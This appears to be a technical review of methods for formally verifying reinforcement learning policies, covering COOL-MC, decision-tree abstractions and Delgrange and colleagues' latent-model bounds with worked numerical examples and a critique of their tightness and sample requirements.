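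To find errors, they wrote the taxi's movement rules, the choices of a forest and some unwanted behaviour as constraints on a run of fixed length. The solver Z3 then searched for a run that satisfied all of them. Passengers reappear at random locations, but the constraints allow any location, so the search shows which runs are possible, not how probable they are. For runs of 6 to 9 steps, Z3 took 0.25 to 0.49 seconds per run, and 77% to 90% of these runs also occurred under the network. When the constraints described the network directly, a search for a run of 2 steps timed out after 20 minutes.

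The search found cases where the taxi hits a wall and others where it circles without picking anyone up, errors that had not appeared despite many simulations. A counterexample proves that the network has an error if it also occurs under the network, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that the network has none, because Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues had no bound on how much the trees differ from the network. They suggested using trees that return a set of actions always including the network's choice, which would make an unsuccessful search conclusive, but left this to future work.

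Their second use of the trees does provide a guarantee. An algorithm constructs a new controller that must visit a gas station every 30 steps and otherwise takes the action a tree selects as often as possible. The controller will make these visits even if the tree imitates the network badly, because the algorithm derives them from the known movement rules. The new controller collected 122 passengers on average, compared with 147 for the tree without the requirement.

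### Building only the states that a policy reaches

When the given model is discrete, a policy can be verified without simplifying its network. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) starts with an MDP written in PRISM's modelling language. The tool queries the network for an action in the initial state, adds the possible successors to a new model, and repeats this for each state it reaches. The model checker Storm then analyses the finished model, which is the Markov chain of the policy. The size and architecture of the network do not matter because the tool uses only the network's outputs.

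This can reduce the model considerably. In a taxi example, the MDP has 8,576 states and the policy reaches 252 of them. In a 10 × 10 grid with two moving obstacles, the policy reaches nearly all of the 1.08 million states, but fixing its actions reduces the number of transitions from 119 million to 29 million. On a laptop with 8 GB of RAM, Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP but checked the policy's chain in less than 4 minutes, after about 52 minutes of construction. On a 12 × 12 grid, checking the chain also failed.

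COOL-MC originally treated a random policy as if it always took its most probable action. Gross and Spieker instead include every action with positive probability and weight the transitions by those probabilities. For a policy in a version of the climbing game Crazy Climber, the original method gave a probability of 0 for an eventual collision, while the full calculation gave 1. The result of 0 was wrong, although a result of 1 over unlimited time is compatible with a small risk at each step, as with the restarting machine earlier. The full calculation covered 40,960 states instead of 8,192 and took 1,313 seconds instead of 146. It requires discrete states and actions and a policy without memory.

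*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies COOL-MC to treatment policies in ICU-Sepsis, an MDP small enough for ordinary model checkers. The tool automatically generates clinically meaningful labels and analyzes which patient features matter. One feature was the most important in 93.4% of states, and removing it reduced the probability of survival the most. These probabilities are calculated for the MDP, so they apply to patients only to the extent that the MDP represents them accurately.

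### The state of the field in 2026

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) classifies methods by whether they are formal or probabilistic, whether they examine single decisions or whole trajectories, and how strong their guarantees are. Methods for single decisions, called step-wise, have the most mature tools. They typically check properties such as whether a robot with an obstacle directly ahead could ever choose to move forward, given some range of sensor noise. These checks require no model of the environment. But as Marzari and colleagues point out, a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as errors accumulate.

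The survey is less complete on multi-step methods, which examine trajectories. Its main table classifies only three entries as multi-step, and it does not cite COOL-MC or the work of Bacci and Parker, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, or Delgrange and colleagues. It lists the method of Carr and colleagues as step-wise, although that method checks properties of entire runs.

Its assessment of the open problems nevertheless agrees with the results above. Multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks, and the number of states to consider grows quickly with the time horizon. For systems with known dynamics, bounds on the reachable states also become looser at each step. For recurrent policies, an abstraction may include memory values that no real history could produce. Most methods assume that the dynamics are known or accurately approximated, while deployed systems face disturbances and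 changing conditions.

### What each method has to know

Bacci and Parker (2022) mention an alternative that needs no given model. It learns an approximation of the environment and provides a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which means that an estimate is close to the true value with high probability. The latent-model method takes this approach, and the table compares it with the methods above.

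| Method | Dynamics | States | Source of randomness | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacci and Parker, 2020 | Known | Continuous | Action faults with stated probabilities | Sound upper bound on failure of the network within k steps |
| Bacci and Parker, 2022 | Known | Continuous | The policy | Sound upper bound on failure of the network within k steps |
| Carr and colleagues | Known | Discrete | Environment and policy | Exact for the extracted controller |
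| Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, search for errors | Known | Discrete | Environment, without probabilities | Real counterexamples, but no proof that the network is safe |
| Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, new controller | Known | Discrete | Environment, without probabilities | Sound for the new controller |
| Gross and colleagues; Gross and Spieker | Known | Discrete | Environment; later also the policy | Exact for the network |
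| Delgrange and colleagues | Unknown, sampled | Continuous or discrete | Environment and policy | Statistical, for the distilled policy, on average over the states it visits |

For CartPole, MOSAIC needs the equations of motion, and its bound holds for every starting state in a box, but only for 7 steps. A latent model needs only recorded transitions, and a checker can use it to evaluate properties without a time limit. However, the results lack the certainty of MOSAIC's bound and are not guaranteed to hold for each individual starting state.

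## What a check on the latent model proves about the real environment

A model checker gives correct values for a latent model, but an operator needs values for the real environment. Delgrange and colleagues (AAAI 2022) prove upper bounds on the difference between a real value and its latent counterpart, and show how to estimate these bounds from recorded transitions.

### One policy in two systems

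The distilled policy π̄ can run in the real environment, using φ and ψ, or directly in the latent model. Each run is a Markov chain, and the theory bounds the difference between the two chains.

Let ξ be the stationary distribution of π̄ in the real environment. The local losses are

L_R = E |R(s, ā) − R̄(φ(s), ā)|

L_P = E TV(φP(· | s, ā), P̄(· | φ(s), ā)),

where E is the average over states s from ξ and latent actions ā from π̄, and R(s, ā) is the reward for the real action ψ(s, ā). These are the local losses of DeepMDP, in the same notation, with two changes: ψ allows for continuous actions, and total variation replaces the general Wasserstein distance because any two distinct codes are at distance 1.

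The choice of ξ matters because the losses measure the latent model's accuracy only on the states ξ covers. Suppose the original policy for LunarLander never tilts the spacecraft by more than 20 degrees, while the distilled copy exceeds that angle 5% of the time. Losses averaged over the original policy's states could be zero however wrong the latent model's predictions were for larger tilts. Delgrange and colleagues warn in their appendix that the distilled policy may enter states the original never reaches and behave poorly there because the training data do not include them.

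*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* adds that the original network needs a real state as input, so it can act in the latent model only if the real environment runs alongside, and a model checker cannot analyse that combination. Weighting the latent model's errors by its own stationary distribution would not work either, because the errors would distort the weights.

### What the environment has to satisfy

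The theory makes three assumptions. The first is that the environment is ergodic, which excludes, for example, a machine that can break permanently. In the long run, such a machine is always broken, so ξ gives no weight to the states in which it works, and the losses contain no information about them. Without ergodicity, according to Delgrange and colleagues, the guarantees hold only within a bottom strongly connected component, a set of states that the system never leaves and within which it can reach any state from any other.

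Restarts solve this problem for episodic tasks. If every episode eventually ends and the next one begins in the same initial state, the system returns to that state from every state it can reach, so the states it visits form a single component. The argument fails if a policy can prolong an episode forever, for instance by hovering in a simulator without a time limit. A time limit prevents this, but the state should then include the elapsed time, because otherwise the next state depends on information missing from the current one.

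The formal definition also requires the chain to be aperiodic, which rules out a task whose episodes all last exactly 200 steps. The requirement matters little for the bounds, because their derivation only needs a distribution that one step of π̄ leaves unchanged, and a periodic chain has one too.

The second assumption is that rewards lie between −½ and ½. Any bounded reward can be rescaled to this range, but the errors must then be converted back to the original units. If the original rewards run from −100 to 100, an error of 0.5 in the rescaled value is an error of 100 in the original units. Unbounded rewards violate the assumption, but the bound for reachability does not involve rewards.

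The third is that a state and its code have the same labels. Copying the label bits into the code, as in the CartPole example, ensures this if the program can evaluate every label from the observed state, so a hazard that the sensors do not register cannot be a label. If a share m of the visited states had wrong labels, the reachability bound would grow by up to m/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, mislabelling 1% of the visited states would be enough to make the bound useless.

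### From one-step errors to a bound on reachability

For a reachability or constrained reachability property, let V(s) be the real discounted value from state s under π̄, and let V̄(φ(s)) be the latent value from the corresponding code. Let Δ be the average of |V(s) − V̄(φ(s))| over ξ. The proof by Delgrange and colleagues uses values of state-action pairs, but the reasoning is the same:

1. In some states, the property is already decided, because the state is a target or violates the constraint. The code has the same labels, so both values are 1 or both are 0, and there is no error.
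2. In every other state, each value is γ times the average value at the next step. These averages can differ because the real environment and the latent model give the next codes different probabilities. Latent values lie between 0 and 1, so this contributes at most the total variation between the two distributions, which is L_P on average.
3. The averages can also differ because the real next state s′ has a value other than V̄(φ(s′)). If s has distribution ξ, then s′ has distribution ξ as well, so this contributes at most Δ on average.

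Together these give Δ ≤ γ(L_P + Δ), and therefore

Δ ≤ γL_P / (1 − γ).

This formula uses only the discount factor and one number measured in the environment, whereas the DeepMDP bound for rewards contains a Lipschitz constant.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) comes from repetition. The chain stays in ξ, so the average transition error is L_P at the first step, at the second step and at every later one. The discounted contributions are γL_P, γ²L_P, γ³L_P and so on. With L_P = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, they add up as follows:

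| Steps included | Largest total contribution |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 |
| 10 | 0.0095 |
| 100 | 0.0628 |
| 500 | 0.0983 |
| No limit | 0.0990 |

If a model assigns a thousandth of the probability to the wrong next states at each step, the value it gives for a property can be off by almost a tenth.

### How tight the bound is

For some systems the bound is nearly exact. One example is a machine that fails with probability 0.0005 at each step, restarts after a failure and otherwise keeps running. If its latent model leaves out failure, the checker gives a failure value of 0, while the real value from "running" is 0.047 with γ = 0.99. The transition loss is about 0.0005, so the bound is 0.049. The checker's result of 0 therefore means only that the average failure value is at most 0.049.

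For other systems the bound is very loose. One example is the restarting version of machine A, which spends 90.9% of its time in "running", with machine B as its latent model. The transition error is 0.01 in "running" and zero elsewhere, so L_P is 0.0091 and the bound is 0.90. The property "no goal until failure" has a value of 0.182 in A and 0.273 in B, and the average difference over ξ is only 0.083.

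The proof loses this precision in its third step, which adds the error at the next state even if the current state has already decided the property. After a failure or a success, the machine restarts in "running", where A and B differ, and the bound includes this difference even though the attempt is over. Leaving out these restarts would reduce the bound in this example to 0.083, which equals the true difference. The third step loosens the bound most for systems with short episodes, because they restart most often.

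### Rewards and other properties

For ordinary returns, the bound on the average difference in value is still DeepMDP's (L_R + γ · K_V · L_P) / (1 − γ), but a discrete latent model makes K_V computable. Let K_R be the largest difference between the rewards of two codes under π̄, and let K_P be the largest total variation between their next-code distributions. Delgrange and colleagues set K_V to the smaller of R̄_max/(1 − γ) and K_R/(1 − γK_P), where R̄_max is the largest absolute latent reward. Total variation never exceeds 1, so γK_P is always below 1, which was a strong assumption in DeepMDP.

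However, R̄_max/(1 − γ) can be too small by a factor of two. If we call this constant K, latent values lie between −K and K, so two of them can differ by 2K, and a shift in probability can change their average by up to 2K times the total variation. In one counterexample, the real system has a single state and a reward of ½ at every step. Its latent copy moves with probability 0.0001 to a second state with a reward of −½ and returns with the same probability. With γ = 0.99, the real value exceeds the latent one by 0.97. R̄_max/(1 − γ) is 50, which gives a bound of only 0.50, while K_R/(1 − γK_P) is about 98, which gives a correct bound of 0.97. An operator should therefore use K_R/(1 − γK_P), or K_R/(1 − γ), which is never smaller and doesn't require comparing every pair of codes. The reachability bound is unaffected because its values lie between 0 and 1.

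Delgrange and colleagues also prove the local bisimulation bound that Gelada and colleagues had speculated about. They combine the real and latent state spaces into one system, with π̄ choosing the actions in both, and measure the bisimulation distance between each real state and its latent code. The average distance over ξ is at most γL_P/(1 − γ) if the distance depends only on labels, and at most L_R + γL_P · K_R/(1 − γK_P) if it depends on rewards instead.

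This guarantee is stronger than a separate bound for each property. The distance is the largest difference over a family of properties, so the average difference would stay below the bound even if the worst property were chosen separately for every state. An operator can check 50 of these properties and single out the worst result without correcting for the number checked. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* describes the family as including discounted versions of reachability, safety and general ω-regular properties, which can express requirements such as visiting a charging station again and again.

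### From an average to a single state

All these bounds concern averages over ξ. A good policy rarely visits the states just before a crash, so a model could be completely wrong about those states and still have a small loss.

Delgrange and colleagues also adapt DeepMDP's bound for individual states to reachability. For any two real states s₁ and s₂ with the same code,

|V(s₁) − V(s₂)| ≤ γL_P / (1 − γ) · (1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂)).

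The average Δ weights the error at s₁ by ξ(s₁), so that error is at most Δ/ξ(s₁), and likewise for s₂. Both states have the same latent value, so their real values differ by at most the sum of the two errors. Small losses therefore also limit how much the values of two states can differ when φ maps them to the same latent state. Delgrange and colleagues call this the quality of the representation, as opposed to the quality of the abstraction.

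If L_P = 0.001, γ = 0.99 and the agent spends 1% of its time in each of two states, the bound on the difference between their values is 19.8. No two values can differ by more than 1, so this bound is uninformative. Delgrange and colleagues state the result for all pairs of states and do not discuss continuous spaces, where the formula usually divides by zero.

The initial state has the same problem, although it is usually the one that an operator asks about. If every episode starts in one fixed state and lasts 200 steps, that state accounts for 0.5% of the time. The average bound of 0.099 becomes 19.8 there. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 at the start, L_P would have to be about 0.000005. (Later work on composing policies derives a bound for the initial state of each room in a larger environment.)

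In continuous spaces, a bound Δ on the average error still gives useful guarantees that don't require dividing by the probability of a single point. By Markov's inequality, the share of time spent in states with an error above c is at most Δ/c, so an average of 0.099 means that the error exceeds 0.5 at most 19.8% of the time. For a region that takes up a share p of the time, the average error within the region is at most Δ/p. These guarantees also become weak for rare regions.

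### Estimating the losses from a run

The reward loss, L_R, is easy to estimate because each step of a run gives a real reward to compare with the predicted one. If the reward also depends on the next state, the average gap between observed and predicted rewards is an upper bound on L_R, and an upper bound is sufficient.

The transition loss is harder because a run provides only one sample from each distribution of next codes. Estimating the whole distribution would require a simulator that can return to the same state many times. Delgrange and colleagues therefore estimate an upper bound on L_P, here written L_P⁺. It compares the prediction with the single code that occurred, and its estimate from T steps is

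(1/T) · Σ_t [1 − P̄(φ(s_{t+1}) | φ(s_t), ā_t)].

Each term is a contribution like the 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 in the CartPole example. On average, the estimate is not too low because, by Jensen's inequality, the distance to an average distribution is at most the average distance to its samples.

The estimate of the transition error can be much too high when the environment's transitions are random. Suppose the real next code is x with probability 0.7 and y with probability 0.3, and the latent model predicts exactly these probabilities. The true transition error is zero, but the estimate adds 0.3 whenever x occurs and 0.7 whenever y occurs, so it averages 0.7 · 0.3 + 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.42. Even a perfect latent model of the restarting machine A would have an estimated loss of 0.167, which would give a reachability bound of 16.5.

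Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is sensitive to the randomness of the latent model whereas L_P is not, so L_P will often be lower in practice. That explanation does not apply when the environment is deterministic, as CartPole is between restarts. Each state and action then has only one possible next code, so L_P and L_P⁺ are equal, and any randomness in the latent model is a real prediction error. Most of the transition losses they measured were between 0.2 and 0.6, which can't be attributed to the estimation method when the dynamics are deterministic.

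### How many steps the estimates need

To find out how precise the estimates are, Delgrange and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality. For T independent samples between 0 and 1, it limits the probability that their average is off by ε or more to 2e^(−2Tε²). Two losses give twice that probability. Setting the total to at most δ yields their Lemma 3.4: both estimates are within ε of L_R and L_P⁺, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

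T ≥ ln(4/δ) / (2ε²)

steps. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, the values used in the 2021 experiments, this is about 33,400 steps. The number does not depend on the size of the latent model or on the number of state variables, which is the main attraction of measuring an average.

Precision in the losses is not precision in the values, though. The reachability bound multiplies L_P by 99 when γ = 0.99, so an uncertainty of 0.01 in the loss becomes an uncertainty of 0.99 in the bound. Theorem 3.5 corrects for this. To add no more than ε to the bound on returns, it requires

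T ≥ ln(4/δ) · (1 + γK_V)² / (2ε²(1 − γ)²)

steps. With γ = 0.99 and an illustrative K_V of 1, this comes to about 1.3 billion. If K_V were 100, the largest value possible with rewards between −½ and ½, it would be 3.3 trillion.

Reachability alone is cheaper because K_V plays no part. Inserting the required precision into Lemma 3.4 gives these numbers for δ = 0.005:

| γ | Factor γ/(1 − γ) | Largest L_P for a bound of 0.05 | Steps to estimate the bound to within 0.01 |
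|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.0056 | 2.7 million |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.00051 | 328 million |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.00005 | 33 billion |

The discount factor determines how many future steps effectively count toward a property, roughly 10, 100 and 1,000 in the three rows. Each tenfold increase in steps requires a model ten times as accurate and a test run 100 times as long.

Direct testing takes far fewer steps to check a single property. By the same inequality, about 30,000 independent episodes are enough to estimate the property's discounted value from the usual starting conditions to within 0.01 at the same confidence level. If each episode lasts 200 steps, this is 6 million steps instead of 328 million, and the result has no modelling error. The latent model's only compensating advantage is that it covers many properties and situations in the middle of an episode.

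### Samples from a single trajectory

Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent samples, but consecutive steps of a run are strongly correlated. The proof of Lemma 3.4 argues in one sentence that, because the environment is ergodic, each transition can be treated as an independent draw from ξ in the limit. Ergodicity does make the distribution of a single transition approach ξ over time, but the next transition still depends on the current one.

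Suppose that a policy alternates between two modes and stays in each for 10,000 steps on average. The transition error is 0 in one mode and 0.6 in the other, so L_P is 0.3. A run of 33,400 steps contains only three or four stays, so its average error could easily be 0.1 or 0.5, even though the precision calculated from the lemma would be 0.01.

One remedy is to keep only transitions that are far enough apart to be nearly independent, but in an unknown environment nobody knows how far that is. Restarting the environment is more practical because separate episodes are independent. If all episodes have the same length, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average loss of each episode, so the bound requires 33,400 episodes instead of 33,400 individual samples. With 200 steps per episode, that is about 6.7 million steps. Fewer may be enough, since correlations within an episode are rarely perfect,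 but proving this requires more knowledge of the environment.

The inequality also holds only if the latent model was fixed before the samples were drawn. Reusing the training data would make the losses look too small. Choosing among several models has a similar effect, because the lowest of many estimates is likely to be an underestimate. Delgrange and colleagues made such a choice, selecting the model with the best trade-off between measured losses and return. Dividing δ by 100 covers 100 candidate models at once and raises the requirement from 33,400 samples to only about 56,400. Estimating the selected model's losses again from a fresh run also works.

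### Which policy the guarantee covers

The guarantees do not extend to the original network, because no term in the bounds measures how much the copy, π̄, differs from it. The two can have similar returns but different risks, for example if the copy makes slightly better progress but crashes slightly more often. Model checking the copy can reveal its higher risk, but a good result for the copy does not show that the original is safe.

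Delgrange and colleagues suggest that a failed distillation can at least indicate that the original policy lacks robustness. This may be the case if small deviations lead to states that the policy handles badly. But the latent space could equally be too coarse, or training could have gone wrong, so a failure is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish that the policy lacks robustness.

The guarantee also applies only to the environment in which the agent recorded the transitions. A heavier pole or a worn motor changes the transition probabilities, and therefore both ξ and L_P. Bounds computed from simulator measurements apply only to the simulator, so an operator who deploys the policy on a physical machine has to measure the losses again there.

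## Learning the latent model with a variational autoencoder

The bounds apply to any discrete latent model that preserves labels, however it was trained, but they are useful only if the losses are small. Training therefore has to find codes that make the next code easy to predict and still carry enough information for a policy to act well. Delgrange and colleagues aim for both with a variational Markov decision process (VAE-MDP), which is based on a variational autoencoder. "Variational" here means that the encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code.

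Corneil, Gerstner and Brea (2018), in *Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Variational State Tabulation*, had already used such a network to turn continuous observations into a table of discrete states for planning. If two paths through a maze share some discrete states and only one path leads to a reward, an agent can use the table to raise the values along the other path too. Their method had no error bounds and did not distil a policy.

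### The networks and what remains of them

The full VAE-MDP, which learns from recorded traces of an existing policy, has seven parts:

| Part | Input | Output | Role after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| State encoder | Real state | Code | Becomes φ |
| Action encoder | Code, real action | Latent action | None |
| Transition function | Code, latent action | Next code | Part of the latent model |
| Reward model | Code, latent action | Reward | Part of the latent model |
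| State decoder | Code | Real state | Shows what a code stands for |
| Action decoder | Code, latent action | Real action | Becomes ψ |
| Distilled policy | Code | Latent action | Verified and deployed |

Neural networks with two hidden layers of 256 units compute the parameters of these distributions. The deterministic functions φ and ψ return the most probable outputs of the state encoder and the action decoder, respectively. The action decoder receives the state's code but not the real state, so in Pendulum a given latent action produces the same force in all real states that share a code. When the original actions are discrete, as in CartPole, the model keeps them and needs no action encoder or decoder.

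### The evidence lower bound

A good model should assign a high probability to the recorded traces. Calculating this probability directly would require summing over every sequence of codes that could have produced a trace. In CartPole, even with the two label bits fixed, a trace of 200 states has 128^200 possible code sequences, a number with more than 400 digits.

Variational autoencoders avoid the sum by maximizing a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability, the evidence lower bound or ELBO. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ:

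KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_x P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x)).

The KL divergence from P to Q is 0 if the distributions are equal and infinite if Q gives probability 0 to something that has positive probability under P. The log-probability of a trace exceeds its ELBO by the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution over code sequences to the model's distribution over them given that trace.

For a long run, Delgrange and colleagues reduce the ELBO to an average over single transitions from state s to state s′ with action a and reward r. It equals −(D + R), where D is the distortion and R the rate. With continuous actions these are

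D = −E[ ln P(s′ | s̄′) + ln P(a | s̄, ā) + ln P(r | s̄, ā) ]

R = E[ KL(φ(· | s′) ‖ P̄(· | s̄, ā)) + KL(q(· | s̄, a) ‖ π̄(· | s̄)) ],

where s̄ and s̄′ are the codes of s and s′, ā is the latent action and q is the action encoder.

The distortion is the reconstruction error. Its first term trains the state decoder and pushes the state encoder to keep information about the state. The second term does the same for actions. The third trains the reward model and stands in for the reward loss, L_R.

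The rate measures how badly the latent model predicts the codes that the encoders produce. Its first part trains the transition function and pushes the state encoder towards predictable codes. Its second part trains the distilled policy to choose the latent actions that encode the original policy's choices. For example, if the encoders are certain of their outputs, the transition function gives the next code a probability of 0.7, and the distilled policy gives the latent action a probability of 0.5, the transition adds −ln 0.7 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.36 + 0.69 = 1.05 to the rate.

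With discrete actions, the distilled policy learns from the distortion instead, through the term ln π̄(a | s̄), which rewards it for giving the recorded action a high probability. The rate then only compares the next code with a prediction averaged over the distilled policy's actions. Because this comparison leaves out the recorded action, the rate alone cannot train the transition function to distinguish pushing left from pushing right.

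### Reserved bits for labels

As in the earlier CartPole example, the encoder copies the labels into reserved bits, and training affects only the other bits, so the labels are correct from the first training step. The labels also need no reconstruction term, because they can be read directly from the reserved bits.

The five test environments divide their bits as follows:

| Environment | State variables | Original policy | Label bits | Learned bits | Latent actions |
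|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | DQN | 2 | 7 | Original actions |
| MountainCar | 2 | DQN | 3 | 7 | Original actions |
| Acrobot | 6 | DQN | 7 | 6 | Original actions |
| Pendulum | 3 | SAC | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| LunarLander | 8 | SAC | 6 | 10 | 5 |

In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to climb a hill, and in Acrobot, a two-jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line. Only one of Acrobot's seven labels describes the target. The other six record the signs of the arm's coordinates and velocities, so more than half of the latent code is a hand-designed partition. Each additional label takes another bit, and a property that needs a new label requires a new latent model.

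### Gradients through discrete choices

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which makes small changes to the weights in the direction that reduces the objective. A small change either leaves a bit unchanged or flips it, so the bit's gradient is zero almost everywhere. Training therefore uses relaxed Bernoulli variables, which can take any value between 0 and 1.

For each bit the encoder outputs a number α, called a logit. The program adds random noise x from a logistic distribution, divides by a temperature λ and applies the sigmoid function σ(y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−y)):

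relaxed bit = σ((α + x) / λ).

Suppose α is 1 and the noise x is −0.5. At a temperature of 2/3, where training starts, the relaxed bit is σ(0.75) ≈ 0.68. At 0.1 it is σ(5) ≈ 0.993, and it approaches 1 as the temperature approaches 0. Over random draws of x, the bit in that limit is 1 with probability σ(α) ≈ 0.73. The noise does not depend on the weights, so the relaxed bit is a smooth function of α, and gradients can pass through it to the encoder.

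Latent actions use the Gumbel-softmax trick, which works in the same way for a choice among several options. The program adds noise from a Gumbel distribution to each action's logit. Picking the action with the largest sum would give an exact random sample, but this step has no useful gradient either. The program therefore uses a softmax function, which turns the sums into positive weights that add up to 1. If the three sums in Pendulum are 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3, the weights at a temperature of 1/2 are 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04. At a temperature of 0.1, the first action has a weight of more than 0.999.

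The temperatures fall slowly at the rates that Delgrange and colleagues list. The encoder's temperature for state bits is still about 0.25 after a million steps, so training ends with somewhat soft bits, whose values lie between 0 and 1. For evaluation, the researchers switch to bits that are exactly 0 or 1.

### Posterior collapse

Variational autoencoders often learn to ignore their codes, a failure called posterior collapse. The rate, like DeepMDP's transition loss, is zero if every state has the same code.

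*Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) showed that the ELBO may not penalize a decoder that ignores the code. The information that codes carry about the data lies between H − D and R, where H is the constant entropy of the data, D is the distortion and R is the rate. With sufficiently flexible networks, every combination with D + R = H is achievable and has the same ELBO. These combinations range from zero distortion, where the code contains everything about the data, to zero rate, where the decoder reproduces the distribution of the data without using the code.

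In Alemi and colleagues' toy experiment, a hidden variable with two values generated noisy observations that carried 0.5 nats of information about it (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A model trained with the ELBO matched the distribution of the data, but its rate was only 0.0002 nats. When they instead trained the same model to minimize distortion at a target rate of 0.5 nats, its rate was 0.4999 nats and it recovered the two hidden values almost perfectly. Dozens of random initializations gave essentially the same results.

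The decoders of a VAE-MDP are normal distributions, which are too simple to reproduce the data without an informative code. Collapse therefore increases distortion, and Delgrange and colleagues describe it as a poor local optimum. Training can still get stuck there, probably because an untrained decoder reconstructs badly from any code, while using a single code for every input lowers the rate immediately.

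A collapsed model can pass the test that the theory prescribes. If nearly all safe CartPole states share one code, the model predicts that code almost perfectly, the transition loss is close to zero, and the bound is valid and tight. However, the distilled policy must use the same action probabilities in all of these states, whichever way the pole is leaning, so it cannot balance the pole. Small losses are therefore meaningful only if the distilled policy also achieves a good return.

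### Annealed weights

The first remedy changes the objective during training. Delgrange and colleagues maximize

−(D + β · R) + α · H(φ),

where α is now a weight, not a logit, and H(φ) is the entropy of the codes over all visited states. The entropy is zero if every state has the same code and largest if all codes are equally common. For the first 10,000 steps β is 0, so unpredictable codes cost nothing, and α is 10, which strongly rewards variety. Both then move gradually towards the values that restore the ELBO. With the published rates for CartPole they develop as follows:

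| Steps since the start of annealing | Entropy weight α | Rate weight β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 8.2 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 3.7 | 0.993 |
| 500,000 | 0.07 | 1.000 |

Until the weights reach their final values, the objective is not a lower bound on the log-probability of the traces. Delgrange and colleagues found both weights necessary because without them the latent space collapsed into a single state and action after a few training steps. Raising the weight of the KL term from 0 to 1 was an existing technique, but Alemi and colleagues considered it less general than choosing a target rate.

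### Replay buffers that favour rare codes or poor fits

The second remedy changes how training data is chosen. The program stores up to a million transitions in a replay buffer and trains on random batches of 128. A uniform buffer gives every stored transition the same chance of being drawn, so common situations dominate the batches.

In the bucket-based buffer, a transition's priority is the number of steps so far divided by the number of times its code has occurred. After 100,000 steps, a transition whose code has occurred 50,000 times has a priority of 2, and one whose code has occurred 100 times has a priority of 1,000. For CartPole, the chance of selection is proportional to the cube root of the priority, so the transition with the rarer code is about eight times as likely to enter a batch. The loss-based buffer gives higher priority to transitions with a poor individual ELBO. In both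 buffers, importance weights reduce the influence of transitions that are selected too often.

Delgrange and colleagues compared the bucket-based buffer with a uniform one in CartPole by plotting how often each latent state occurred during training. With the uniform buffer, the latent space collapsed to two of its 512 states, while the bucket-based buffer kept many more in use. Across the four comparisons in their appendix, uniform sampling left two latent states in use in one case, one in another and a few in the remaining two. They used the bucket-based buffer for the three environments with discrete actions and the loss-based one for Pendulum and LunarLander. The plots show that prioritization helps, but not how often collapse occurs over repeated runs.

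### States that only the copy reaches

Delgrange and colleagues propose two ways to handle states that the distilled policy reaches but the original does not. One is to train the original policy from random starting states, so that it also learns to act in unusual situations. The other, called ε-mimic, uses both policies to record the data. At each step, the distilled policy chooses the action with probability ε, and otherwise the original does. The data then include states that follow the distilled policy's mistakes, along with the original policy's actions in those states.

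They used both for Acrobot and Pendulum, where ε started at 1/2 and fell towards 0, and neither for the other three environments. The mixture helps only if the original policy can recover from the copy's mistakes, because otherwise the copy learns from bad examples.

### Results in five environments

For each environment, Delgrange and colleagues trained five VAE-MDPs with different random seeds and reported medians and interquartile ranges. Each experiment used 8 processor cores and 128 GB of memory. The plots cover a million training steps. The distortion falls while the rate stays away from zero, so the models did not collapse. The distilled policies eventually reach returns close to those of the originals.

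Before measuring the losses, Delgrange and colleagues replaced the trained transition function, which treats the bits of the next code as independent, with observed frequencies. They simulated each environment for 200,000 steps and counted how often each code and action led to each next code. LunarLander has 65,536 codes and 5 latent actions, or 327,680 combinations. A policy visits only some of them, and may visit many of those only a few times. If a combination is observed once, the code that followed it gets probability 1, which would look like a perfect prediction on the same data. A sound measurement of the losses therefore needs steps that were not used for the counts.

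The reward losses stayed low, but most transition losses ended between 0.2 and 0.6. Delgrange and colleagues write that these values bound the average bisimulation distance, but their theorem first multiplies the transition loss by γ/(1 − γ). With a loss of 0.2, the reachability bound is below 1 only if γ is below 0.83, a horizon of about six steps. With a loss of 0.6, γ would have to be below 0.625. At γ = 0.99, the bound is at least 19.8 for any loss in this range, so it gives no information.

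The evaluation covered training, losses and returns, but not the value of any safety property. It shows that a code of 9 to 16 bits can preserve enough information to copy a policy in these environments, but leaves open whether the resulting models are accurate enough to verify one.

### Why a better ELBO need not mean a smaller loss

The theory requires a small total variation between predicted and real next codes, but the rate contains a KL divergence. Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing it does not necessarily provide the theoretical guarantees, though they found it a good proxy in practice. The measured bounds are still valid because they do not depend on how the model was trained.

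Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P ‖ Q) / 2).

By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.02 limits the total variation to 0.1, while a divergence of 2 or more gives no useful limit. If the encoder is deterministic and the model assigns probability p to the observed next code, the divergence is exactly −ln p and the total variation is exactly 1 − p. For p = 0.7, Pinsker's inequality gives a limit of 0.42, while the true value is 0.30. The average total variation over many transitions is then at most 1 − e^(−k), where k is the average divergence.

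A divergence near zero would therefore guarantee a small transition loss, at least on the training distribution. But the ELBO adds the rate to the distortion, so training can improve the total by raising the rate if reconstruction improves enough. The remedies for collapse deliberately encourage this trade-off. The rate is also an average over the states visited by the original policy, or the mixture in ε-mimic, whereas the bounds require an average over the states visited by the distilled policy. With discrete actions, the rate also averages the prediction over actions, while the transition loss evaluates each action separately.

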